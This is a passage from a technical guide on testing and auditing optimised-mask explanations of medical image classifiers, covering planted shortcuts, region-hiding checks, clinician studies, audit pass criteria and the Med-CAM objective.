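Retraining on altered images makes the infill familiar to the classifier. The examiner computes a mask for every training and test image, replaces the marked pixels and trains a new classifier on the altered training images. Because this classifier has seen thousands of images with infill, a fall in accuracy probably means that the replaced pixels contained information about the diagnosis. For comparison, the examiner trains a second classifier on images with equally large areas replaced in random places.

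If a classifier trained on ordinary images has an AUC of 0.92, one trained on images with random holes 0.90, and one trained on images without the marked pixels 0.80, those pixels held information that was hard to replace. If the last figure is also 0.90, the masks may have marked irrelevant pixels, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. The shape and position of the holes may also reveal the diagnosis, as in the masks that Jethani and colleagues studied.

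Chest X-rays can contain much redundant information. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on X-rays with a rectangle containing both lungs removed. The classifiers still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A retraining test of a mask that correctly marked the lungs could therefore have understated the mask's relevance, because the loss of accuracy was modest.

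This test also replaces the classifier the hospital wanted to understand. It shows what the images contain, but the original classifier may have used only part of that. It can't confirm an individual patient's mask either, because the result is an average over the dataset. The test also takes a lot of computing time. Charachon and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for Fong and Vedaldi's search. At that rate, masks for their 11,917 training X-rays would take about 56 hours before any retraining began. The test is therefore more useful to developers comparing explanation methods than to hospitals checking a finished product.

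### Plant a shortcut

In all the tests so far, nobody knows the correct explanation. An examiner can create a case with a known answer by adding an artificial marker to the training images of one class. The classifier learns to use the marker, so a faithful mask should cover it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a shortcut in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. The classifier counted as relying on it if more than 85% of these images then moved to the shortcut's class. For an ordinary classifier, the figure had to stay below 10%.

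The tests covered four gradient-based methods but no optimised masks. The table shows how closely the average map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, measured by SSIM.

| Images and classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
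| Knee, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the classifier did not. For SmoothGrad on knees, the difference between the two cases was only 0.01. A person who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound classifier was using a shortcut. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods revealed it reliably.

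An examiner who doesn't know about the shortcut may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave such an examiner no clear warning. Maps from the two kinds of classifier differed, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.39 for three of the methods on hand and knee images. But the repeatability results show that maps from separately trained classifiers can differ as much without any planted shortcut, so a difference alone doesn't identify the faulty classifier.

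They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had been told about possible shortcuts and shown results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept named in advance affects the output. The participants were not radiologists judging X-rays, but the result is a reason not to rely on people to notice a shortcut in a heatmap.

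*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It also compares explanations from classifiers with and without a shortcut, using a score that works across all types of explanation, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In medical imaging, Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP for their study because earlier work had found it better than gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, on images with shortcuts. SHAP divides an image into patches and estimates each patch's contribution by altering many combinations of them. Like a deletion mask, SHAP measures how the classifier's score changes when part of the image is removed, but it doesn't search for the best mask.

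iGOS++ exposed a COVID-19 classifier's reliance on printed characters, which suggests that optimised masks can find shortcuts, but nobody had planted those characters as a test. A controlled test needs one classifier that relies on a planted marker and one that doesn't, with masks computed for both on images that contain the marker. A deletion mask should give fewer false alarms than a gradient map, because deleting a marker the classifier ignores adds to the mask's penalty without lowering the classifier's score. This expectation still needs to be tested on masks.

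The examiner should also plant several kinds of shortcut, because passing a test with one bright tag shows only that the method can find bright tags. A mask that favours compact regions can easily find a marker in the corner, but small spots may fall below the break-even point set by the penalties, and an overall change in contrast has no location to find. If the shortcut is a blurred background, a search that uses blur as its infill can't remove it, because blurring an already blurred area hardly changes the image.

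### Hide the region a doctor would examine

One check that needs no explanation method is to hide the clinically relevant part of every test image and measure whether the classifier still performs well. This requires only the images, the classifier's scores and the true diagnoses, so a hospital can do it even if it cannot inspect the model inside the product.

Sourget and colleagues tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset, using automatically drawn outlines of the lungs. They trained classifiers on five versions of the images: the full X-ray, everything except the lungs, only the lungs, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their outline. The rectangle prevents the outline of the missing lungs from revealing the diagnosis. They then tested each classifier on all five versions.

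For all five findings, including pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the classifiers trained on full X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUC was near or below 0.5 for three of the findings. Age, sex and X-ray beam direction can't explain all of the remaining performance, because a simple model that used only these had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, compared with 0.74 for the classifier trained and tested with the rectangle removed.

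Sourget and colleagues conclude that shortcuts probably affected the classifiers. This seems likely, but there are other possible explanations. Real signs of disease can lie outside the lung outline, because fluid collects around the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them. When only the lungs were visible, performance recovered substantially if a rectangle replaced the exact outline, which suggests that something close to the lungs mattered. Hiding parts of an image also creates artificial edges, and the classifiers trained on full X-rays had no such images in their training data. As a control, a radiology resident read 75 of the images to check whether a doctor could still make the diagnosis from clinical signs.

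The same check gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, which doctors assess mainly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. On the Chákṣu dataset of 1,345 retinal photographs, classifiers trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was removed. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.68 with full photographs. These classifiers seem to have needed the disc, although Sourget and colleagues report a possible shortcut in the dataset.

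Hiding a region can also reveal that masks are incomplete. If a pneumonia classifier still performs well when the lungs are hidden, but every mask lies inside the lungs, the masks are leaving out something the classifier can use. The penalties may have removed it from the masks, or the classifier may use it only when the lungs are hidden. Computing masks for the images with hidden lungs would help to identify it.

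### Warning signs and their likely causes

| Test | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Masks of the same image lie in different places | The search stops at different local optima, or several regions work equally well |
| Tiny input changes | The mask moves but the score does not | The method is unstable, or the classifier has switched to other evidence |
| Random parameters | The new mask overlaps the original about as much as a mask from another seed does | The picture, the starting mask or the penalties determine the result |
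| Untrained classifier | The masks have the usual size, position or outline | The penalties, a fixed area or a restriction to one structure |
| New infill | The score falls only with the infill used in the search | An adversarial artefact, or evidence added by that infill |
| Retraining without the marked pixels | Accuracy falls no further than with random holes | Irrelevant marks, the same information elsewhere, or holes that reveal the diagnosis |
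| Planted shortcut, classifier relies on it | The mask misses the shortcut | Penalties that are too strong, an infill that can't remove the shortcut, or a shortcut without a clear location |
| Planted shortcut, classifier ignores it | The mask marks the shortcut anyway | The method responds to conspicuous edges |
| Hidden clinical region | The classifier still performs well | A shortcut, or real signs outside the hidden region |

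## What a clinician can conclude from a mask

Most tests of an explanation method need repeated access to the classifier or to the search that made the mask. A clinician at a workstation usually has neither. She sees only an X-ray, a pneumonia score of 0.91 and a red patch. But she also has information the classifier never received, such as the patient's history and blood results, and a CT scan or the response to antibiotics may later settle the diagnosis.

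What a clinician can conclude from the patch depends on whether it lies on the lesion and whether the classifier's diagnosis is right. She can check the location at once, but it may be days before she knows if the diagnosis was correct. When she has to decide on treatment, she cannot tell from a well-placed patch whether the diagnosis is right.

### Four combinations of mask and diagnosis

Suppose the patch covers the opacity and the patient does have pneumonia. A classifier that has learned to recognise pneumonia should produce this result, but so can one that relies partly on a shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux, who classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Their heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments still revealed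 dataset bias. They segmented the X-rays before classifying them, which may have helped keep the heatmaps in plausible places.

Now suppose the patch covers the same opacity, but the patient has fluid from heart failure and no infection. The mask may still be a faithful explanation, because the classifier responded to the opacity. A clinician who takes the patch as confirmation counts one piece of evidence twice, first when she sees the opacity and again when the software marks it. The false alarms in Chapagai and colleagues' study suggest that a well-placed map is a poor way to catch this error.

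If the patch lies on the shoulder and the patient does have pneumonia, the classifier may have reached the right answer from the wrong evidence, or the map may misrepresent the classifier. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, explain why location alone can't show which is true. They imagine a classifier that relies on either the disease or a confounder, and a map that either reflects the classifier or doesn't. Three of the four pairings can put the map in the wrong place. They call one of these the nightmare scenario, in which people reject a sound classifier because of a bad map.

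The remaining possibility is that the patch is on the shoulder and the diagnosis is wrong. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (2026), on bone tumours, shows examples in which the highlighted regions missed the relevant area when the classifier was wrong. Such pictures can make a misplaced patch look like a warning of a wrong diagnosis, but they are illustrations and don't show how often a misplaced patch accompanies a correct one.

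Suppose a classifier flags 100 patients for pneumonia, 80 of them correctly, and the patch is misplaced in 30% of the correct flags and 60% of the wrong ones. The clinician will then see 36 misplaced patches, 24 of them from patients who do have pneumonia. Misplacement is twice as common when the classifier is wrong, but a clinician who dismissed every flag with a misplaced patch would still be wrong two times out of three. A misplaced patch is a good reason to look at the X-ray again, but it doesn't justify withholding treatment.

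### Why a smooth patch on the lesion is weak evidence

An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. The total-variation penalty smooths almost every mask, so the clinician can learn almost nothing about the classifier from the neat shape of the patch.

The patch's location is more informative, but less than it appears. Suppose the clinician thinks it equally likely that the classifier relies mainly on the opacity or mainly on something else. Suppose also that the patch lands on the opacity 80% of the time when the classifier relies on it, but only 10% of the time when it relies on something else, because the method is good at showing this. Seeing the patch on the opacity then raises the probability that the classifier relies on it from 50% to 89%. But if the patch lands there half the time even when the classifier relies on something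 else, the probability rises only to 62%.

Penalties can push a method towards the second situation, because they favour a compact opacity over a shortcut that lies in scattered dots or in the contrast of the whole image. In the invented X-ray with a side marker, one choice of weights gave a mask that showed the opacity but not the marker. Disease also tends to occur in the same places, so even the average of radiologists' boxes matched the location of pneumonia fairly well in Arun and colleagues' study.

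A clinician can't know how often a particular product marks the lesion when the classifier relies on something else. The vendor could estimate this by planting shortcuts, and that estimate would be more useful to her than examples of well-placed masks.

Neat maps can also do badly on tests of how much the regions they highlight affect the classifier's prediction. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well a classifier's prediction held up when it received only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest. Grad-CAM, whose maps looked focused, scored 0.594, while a random mask scored 0.683. A refined version of Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.735, although its maps looked less focused. The paper treats this mismatch as a reason for caution about the measure, which may be right because the masked images are unlike the training data. But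 Charachon and colleagues' comparison of overlap and relevance scores also suggests that neat maps can do badly on such tests.

### How well maps match radiologists' markings

The overlap between a map and an expert's outline shows how far a clinician can use the map to find disease, but it can't show what the classifier used. This matters in practice because, as Saporta and colleagues note, many large vendors of chest X-ray software include such maps in their products.

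The study tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. None of the seven searches for an optimised mask. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and three others outlined the same findings independently. Because radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, the agreement between the two groups served as a human benchmark. Their outlines overlapped most for an enlarged heart, but even there the average IoU was only 0.720.

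Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its average overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). Its hit rate, which is how often the strongest point of the map falls inside the reference outline, was 29.4% worse. Both comparisons used only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly found the disease, so wrong diagnoses didn't cause the gap.

Lung lesions had the largest gap. The overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' and the hit rate 65.9% worse. If the radiologists' IoU for a finding were 0.50, a gap of 76.2% would leave the map with 0.12. Across all findings, the maps did worse when the diseased area was small, elongated or irregular. When a finding occurred in several places, the map often merged them into one large area that included healthy tissue. (The abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest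 X-ray interpretation* (2022), names small size and complex shape as the conditions with the largest gap, but no longer mentions multiple sites.)

Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the cause. Grad-CAM produced maps of 14 by 14 values, which the software stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Each value covered a square about 143 pixels wide, which may be larger than a nodule. Optimised masks can be finer, but they may also miss small lesions, because the edge penalty for many isolated spots can exceed the drop in the score.

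The results were better for hazy findings. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces of the lung, the map's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. This is probably the most relevant result for the pneumonia patient, because the study excluded pneumonia itself as a clinical diagnosis that an X-ray alone can't establish. But a broad, soft patch may fit another person's outline of a hazy area fairly well, so the result doesn't show that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a doctor. The map's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

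A classifier can be accurate and still produce a poorly placed map. The classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the strongest point of its map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Radiologists hit the device more than 90% of the time.

Maps tended to match better when the classifier was more confident, so Saporta and colleagues suggest that they may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.285, and part of it may come from cases where the diagnosis was wrong and the map was misplaced, since the calculation included the classifier's errors. A confidence score of 0.91 therefore gives little assurance that a particular patch is in the right place.

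### What explanations revealed about COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues learned much more by using explanations on a whole set of X-rays than they could have from a single map. Their classifiers were modelled on published systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 with high accuracy. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. The classifiers could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the disease. Their predictive performance halved when the researchers tested them on X-rays from Spain.

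The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A clinician who saw only a lung map would have had no reason to worry. The pattern emerged only across many X-rays, and even then it was just a list of possible problems, because a map that highlights the upper corners of the image doesn't show what is wrong with them.

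DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays. Swapping the side markers raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for a negative image by 13.85, enough to take a score from 0.001 to 0.999. They suspected the bright corners mattered because patients in the positive images were positioned higher in the frame. When they moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners, the log-odds rose by 6.57, enough to take a score from 0.04 to 0.97. These figures come from individual images, so the effect on other patients could be smaller. However, random patches of the same size rarely had as much effect.

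DeGrave and colleagues also trained a GAN to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The GAN learned from the X-rays and not from the classifiers, so its images show how the two sources differ. When the classifiers were given the altered images, they reliably gave the opposite answer. The altered features were therefore enough together to change the answer, but the test doesn't show how much each one contributed.

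Some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, have no location in the image. Networks could recognise both even at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier might use them there too and pass an external test partly for the wrong reasons. A mask might then mark breast tissue or the heart, and a clinician would have to guess that the classifier was using that region to infer the patient's sex.

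Later work supports the concern, but less strongly for some datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) built classifiers that each looked for one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast predicted the COVID-19 label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. A mask would be a poor tool for finding either. The paper found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals, although other kinds could still be present. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning isn't confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data doesn't necessarily cure it.

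### What happens when clinicians see explanations

Even a correct map helps a patient only if the clinician draws the right conclusion from it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in a University of Michigan article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

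Half of them then saw a model's scores, and the other half saw the scores with a heatmap. Some models were deliberately biased. One, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The table shows how accuracy changed from the starting level, in percentage points.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

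With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain at the top of that range would leave clinicians worse off than without the model. With the ordinary models, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, and the intervals for the two groups overlapped widely.

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients, so they were not misleading. But to benefit, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone, realise that bone density reveals age, infer that the model was using age as a substitute for disease, and discount the score. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An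 optimised mask would also mark a region without explaining why, so there is little reason to expect it to do better, although this study didn't test one.

Wrong advice can have an even stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate, these figures are a poor estimate of what happens in practice, but they show that experience doesn't fully protect a reader.

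Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions or accuracy directly, 23 reported a positive effect. However, the median study had ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias.

Some of the positive results also mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI's prediction. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The review counts this as a positive effect, but the map itself added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. In the only trial in a working emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps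 and did not change their diagnoses.

The review found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its classification was deliberately wrong. In the other, which tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter overreliance. One type used contrasting explanations, which gave clinicians something to weigh against the AI's answer, whereas a single red patch for a single diagnosis does not.

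Several recent studies report that explanations helped, and they tested quite different things:

- In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading took about 25% less time. They had already seen the scans once, however, which could account for some of both gains. The few lesions that the maps missed were mostly under 3 mm or had low contrast.
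- *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested six ophthalmologists, including three of the paper's own authors, on early diabetic eye disease. The explanation consisted of up to 12 boxes around the patches of the retina that contributed most to the score. The model is built to add up evidence from small patches, so the boxes come from its own calculation and don't need a separate search.
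- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) showed participants only correct advice. It can't tell us whether explanations help people to reject an error.
- *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) asked ten specialists to stage lung cancer with a simulated system. Three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt it, and they considered the explanations useful for challenging its advice. These are ratings, and clinicians in other studies have felt helped without becoming more accurate.

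*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) comes closest to showing the hoped-for benefit. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then looked again with the AI's answer, either alone or with a map of the areas it had used. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell on average by 0.056 without the map and 0.154 with it. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by 0.296 without the map and 0.409 with it. A useful explanation should have these effects, but the standard errors were large, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily lead to a better diagnosis.

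### Single patients and many cases

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that clinicians should not rely on current explanations for decisions about single patients. Saporta and colleagues similarly concluded from their measurements that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), heatmaps are not evidence of a model's reasoning unless validated, and the validation should include studies of whether readers become too trusting.

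DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches the clinic, because a model can be accurate at a second hospital while relying on a shortcut that works at both. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) provide a more recent case in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*. They trained seven types of network to recognise schizophrenia from 192 brain scans. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the networks, but their Grad-CAM maps did, and some networks' maps lay mainly outside the brain. Accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer one network to another.

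These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different uses. A developer with 500 maps can notice that a corner is highlighted far more often than it should be, and one odd map hardly matters. A clinician has only one map, which may be the odd one. Bansal and colleagues found, for example, that changing the random seed noticeably changed individual masks but left the averages almost the same.

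Having many maps is not enough to make them reliable, though. If a method favours conspicuous edges in every image, all 500 maps will contain the same error, and Saporta and colleagues' difficulty in telling a bad classifier from a bad map will remain across the whole dataset. DeGrave and colleagues overcame it by swapping markers and moving shoulders in the images, which tested the classifier directly. Jelitzki and colleagues, who did no such experiment, suggest that an implausible map may mean a network has memorised its dataset, which is reasonable but unproven. They also kept only the two networks with the most plausible maps, and the most strongly marked 1% of points for one network did not overlap at all with those for the other.

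The harder disagreement is about whether to show clinicians the maps at all. A radiologist who sees a patch on a side marker might catch an error that the score alone would hide. But the clinicians in the Michigan study mostly couldn't use the maps to catch errors. On present evidence, a vendor should display masks for single patients only after showing that readers do better with them than with the score alone, in a test that includes wrong advice. The case for using explanations to search for faults across many images is much stronger, provided that someone then tests each suspected fault by editing the images.

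### Rules for reading a mask

1. **Read the X-ray before looking at the score or the mask.** Wrong suggestions pulled even very experienced radiologists towards the wrong rating. Reading first may not be enough, because some participants in the study of genetic syndromes gave a right answer and then changed it after seeing wrong advice.
2. **Find out what the colour means.** Deletion and preservation masks can mark different tissue in the same patient.
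3. **Do not become more certain of the diagnosis because the patch lies on the lesion.** Maps can look equally well placed for false alarms, and penalties favour compact patches whatever the classifier uses.
4. **Do not dismiss the diagnosis because the patch lies elsewhere.** The classifier detected support devices very well while the strongest point of its map missed them in almost two-thirds of cases. Look again, and decide on the clinical evidence.
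5. **Do not treat an unmarked area as unused, or as healthy.** A penalty can exclude a region that affects the score, and a preservation mask may leave out a whole diseased lung because the other one is enough.
6. **Search for small and scattered lesions yourself.** The gap between maps and radiologists was largest for lung lesions, and the lesions that Grad-CAM missed on CT were mostly tiny or faint.
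7. **Do not measure the disease by the edge of the patch.** Grad-CAM maps were often larger than the radiologists' outlines, and in an optimised mask the smoothing helps to set the edge.
8. **Report patches on markers, tubes or image borders, even when the diagnosis is right.** One such patch proves little, but a series of them gave DeGrave and colleagues the suspicions that their experiments confirmed.

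## How an auditor should examine an explanation method

Unlike a clinician, an auditor can demand the settings behind a mask, rerun the search and reject the product. The auditor should read the documents first, then set the pass criteria before looking at any masks, because the vendor will have picked good examples and a neat patch on an opacity is persuasive even to someone who knows how little it proves.

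### What to request first

1. The full objective, with every term written out. It shows whether the mask comes from deletion or preservation and what the optimiser was rewarded for. If the objective rewards a high score after masking, the vendor can't offer that high score as independent evidence.
2. Every weight, whether each penalty is a sum or an average, and how the vendor chose the values. Some weights hide a side marker and leave the opacity visible. If the vendor chose them by trial and error, the auditor needs to know which measure decided between the trials.
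3. The images used for that choice. If they include the test images, the reported results are not an independent test.
4. The infill. The auditor has to know which infill the search used in order to test the mask with a different one.
5. The initial mask. A central disc, or a mask copied from the brightness of the image, can leave its own shape in the result.
6. The random seeds, and the number of runs per image. A vendor who runs five seeds and displays the best-looking mask has added a selection step that isn't in the objective.
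7. The threshold, and any smoothing or enlargement after the search. These steps can produce a mask that the optimiser never tested, so the vendor should have measured the score again with the mask that users see.
8. The failed cases, including empty masks, searches that did not converge and preservation masks that lost the original label. An average over the successes hides them. The auditor should also ask what the screen shows after a failure, because some software might substitute another kind of map without telling the reader.
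9. Proof that the users' version is the tested one, with version numbers for the classifier, the explanation software and the settings. A smaller image size or a compressed classifier can change the mask even if the diagnosis stays the same.

The auditor also needs access to the software. Explanations can be tuned to look acceptable, so the auditor should generate the masks, using images the vendor has not seen. If the vendor withholds the weights as a trade secret, the auditor can still test the classifier by hiding the lungs in the images and checking its accuracy, but has no sound basis for accepting the masks.

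### Fixing the pass criteria

The auditor and the vendor should agree before testing on what would count as a failure, because the vendor can explain away almost any result afterwards. The vendor could argue, perhaps correctly, that masks from different seeds disagree because several regions are equally good, or that the mask missed a planted marker because the marker was unrealistic.

Suppose a vendor wants radiologists to use masks to notice when a pneumonia classifier relies on a marker or a tube. The audit plan might contain these criteria:

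- The auditor draws 200 flagged X-rays at random from the hospital's archive. A failed search counts as a failed mask.
- In at least 80% of them, removing the marked region lowers the score more than removing a region of the same size and shape taken from another patient's mask. This must hold for two infills that the search never used.
- Masks from different seeds overlap each other by at least 0.20 more, on average, than they overlap masks from a randomised classifier.
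- When the classifier relies on a planted marker, the mask covers it in at least 90% of images. When the classifier ignores the marker, the mask covers it in at most 10%.

These numbers are illustrative. The right ones depend on how much harm an error would do, and more bad masks are acceptable in a tool for finding faults in a dataset than in a display used for treatment decisions. The method should pass each criterion separately, because in an average, good overlap with radiologists' outlines could make up for a mask that hardly depends on the classifier.

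The plan also has to allow for chance. If 10 of 200 masks fail, the observed failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%. If the plan sets a limit of 5%, it should therefore specify whether the observed rate or the top of the interval has to be below it. Even with no failures in 60 masks, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

A vendor who fails should not be allowed to adjust the weights and repeat the test on the same X-rays; each new attempt needs new images. If the vendor tried 20 worthless settings, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

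### Wording the finding

"The explanations are faithful" is too broad for any audit to support. A finding should name the model, the data and the purpose, and give the result that supports it. For the invented product, it could read:

> We tested masks for 200 adult frontal chest X-rays taken at this hospital in 2025, using version 3.2 of the classifier and the settings in the appendix. In 91% of the X-rays, removing the marked region lowered the pneumonia score more than removing a matched control region did. This supports using the masks to look for regions that affect the score in this patient group. It does not show that a marked region is diseased or that the classifier ignores unmarked regions.

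A hospital that later buys a portable X-ray machine or treats many children can see from this wording that the finding doesn't cover that machine or those patients. The finding also doesn't apply to later versions of the classifier.

### A published case: Med-CAM

*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, April 2026) is a good exercise for an auditor because it gives every term of the objective and makes strong claims for the masks. For each image, the method trains a small network from scratch to output a mask, which takes a few seconds. It therefore runs a separate search for every patient, even though a network produces the mask. Multiplying the image by the mask sets everything outside the mask to zero.

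The objective is a weighted sum of seven terms. In the table, *x* is the image, *e* is the masked image, *y* is the label the classifier gave to *x*, *p* stands for the classifier's probabilities, and *r* is a random background.

| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x),\phi_\ell(e))$ | Similar responses φ inside the classifier, layer by layer |
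| KL divergence | $D_{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(e))$ | The same probabilities as for the full image |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y(e)$ | The highest possible probability for the label *y* |
| Area | $\sum_u m(u)$ | Few marked pixels |
| Binarisation | $\sum_u m(u)(1-m(u))$ | Mask values close to 0 or 1 |
| Total variation | Sum of differences between neighbouring mask values | Smooth, connected regions |
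| Random background | $-\log p_y(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r)$ | A label that survives when random content replaces the rest |

Two of these terms are safeguards. Activation matching discourages masks that preserve the label by activating features that the full image does not. The random background discourages masks that preserve the label only against a black background. But both are penalties, so the optimiser can still choose such a mask if it is small enough to offset the penalty.

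The weights are harder to audit. Suhail and colleagues divide the seven terms into three groups: those that match the classifier's behaviour, those that keep the mask small and crisp, and the random background. They weight these groups 10:100:10 for BACH, a set of breast tissue slides, and 10:150:20 for HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs. They don't give the weight of each term, or any weights for the brain scans and retinal photographs they also tested. The 100 for the second group could go mostly to area or mostly to edges, and in the invented X-ray those two choices removed different parts from the mask.

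The same group's earlier paper, *EXP-CAM*, uses the same seven terms on everyday photographs and does print individual weights, which vary from picture to picture. The area weight is 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade, and two photographs of basketball scenes have smoothing weights of 57 and 27. *EXP-CAM* presents the ability to adjust the weights as an advantage over Grad-CAM, which gives only one map. In a clinic, varying the weights between patients would make their masks hard to compare, so an auditor should ask whether Med-CAM's weights were the same for every image in a dataset.

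*EXP-CAM* also shows how much the mask depends on the weights. With only the terms that match the classifier's behaviour, the mask kept nearly the whole image. Heavy area and smoothing weights reduced it to a small part of the object, and without the area penalty it covered the full object like a segmentation mask. Suhail and colleagues note that their skin masks "almost resemble segmentation masks". This resemblance is a sign of plausibility, but the choice of weights may have produced it.

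### Why the confidence rises

After masking, the classifier's average confidence in its own answer rose from 85% to 96% on the breast slides and from 75% to 93% on the skin lesions. The objective directly rewards this increase, though Suhail and colleagues present it as an improvement.

Take a lesion that scores 0.75 and suppose there are only two classes. If the masked image also scores 0.75, the KL term is 0 and the cross-entropy is 0.29. If the masked image scores 0.93, the cross-entropy falls to 0.07, but the KL term rises to 0.16 because the probabilities have moved away from the original ones. With equal weights, the total is lower at 0.93 (0.23 against 0.29), and lowest at a score of 0.875. In general, if *p* is the original score, these two terms together are smallest when the masked image scores

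$$q^* = \frac{\lambda_{CE}+\lambda_{KL}\,p}{\lambda_{CE}+\lambda_{KL}}$$

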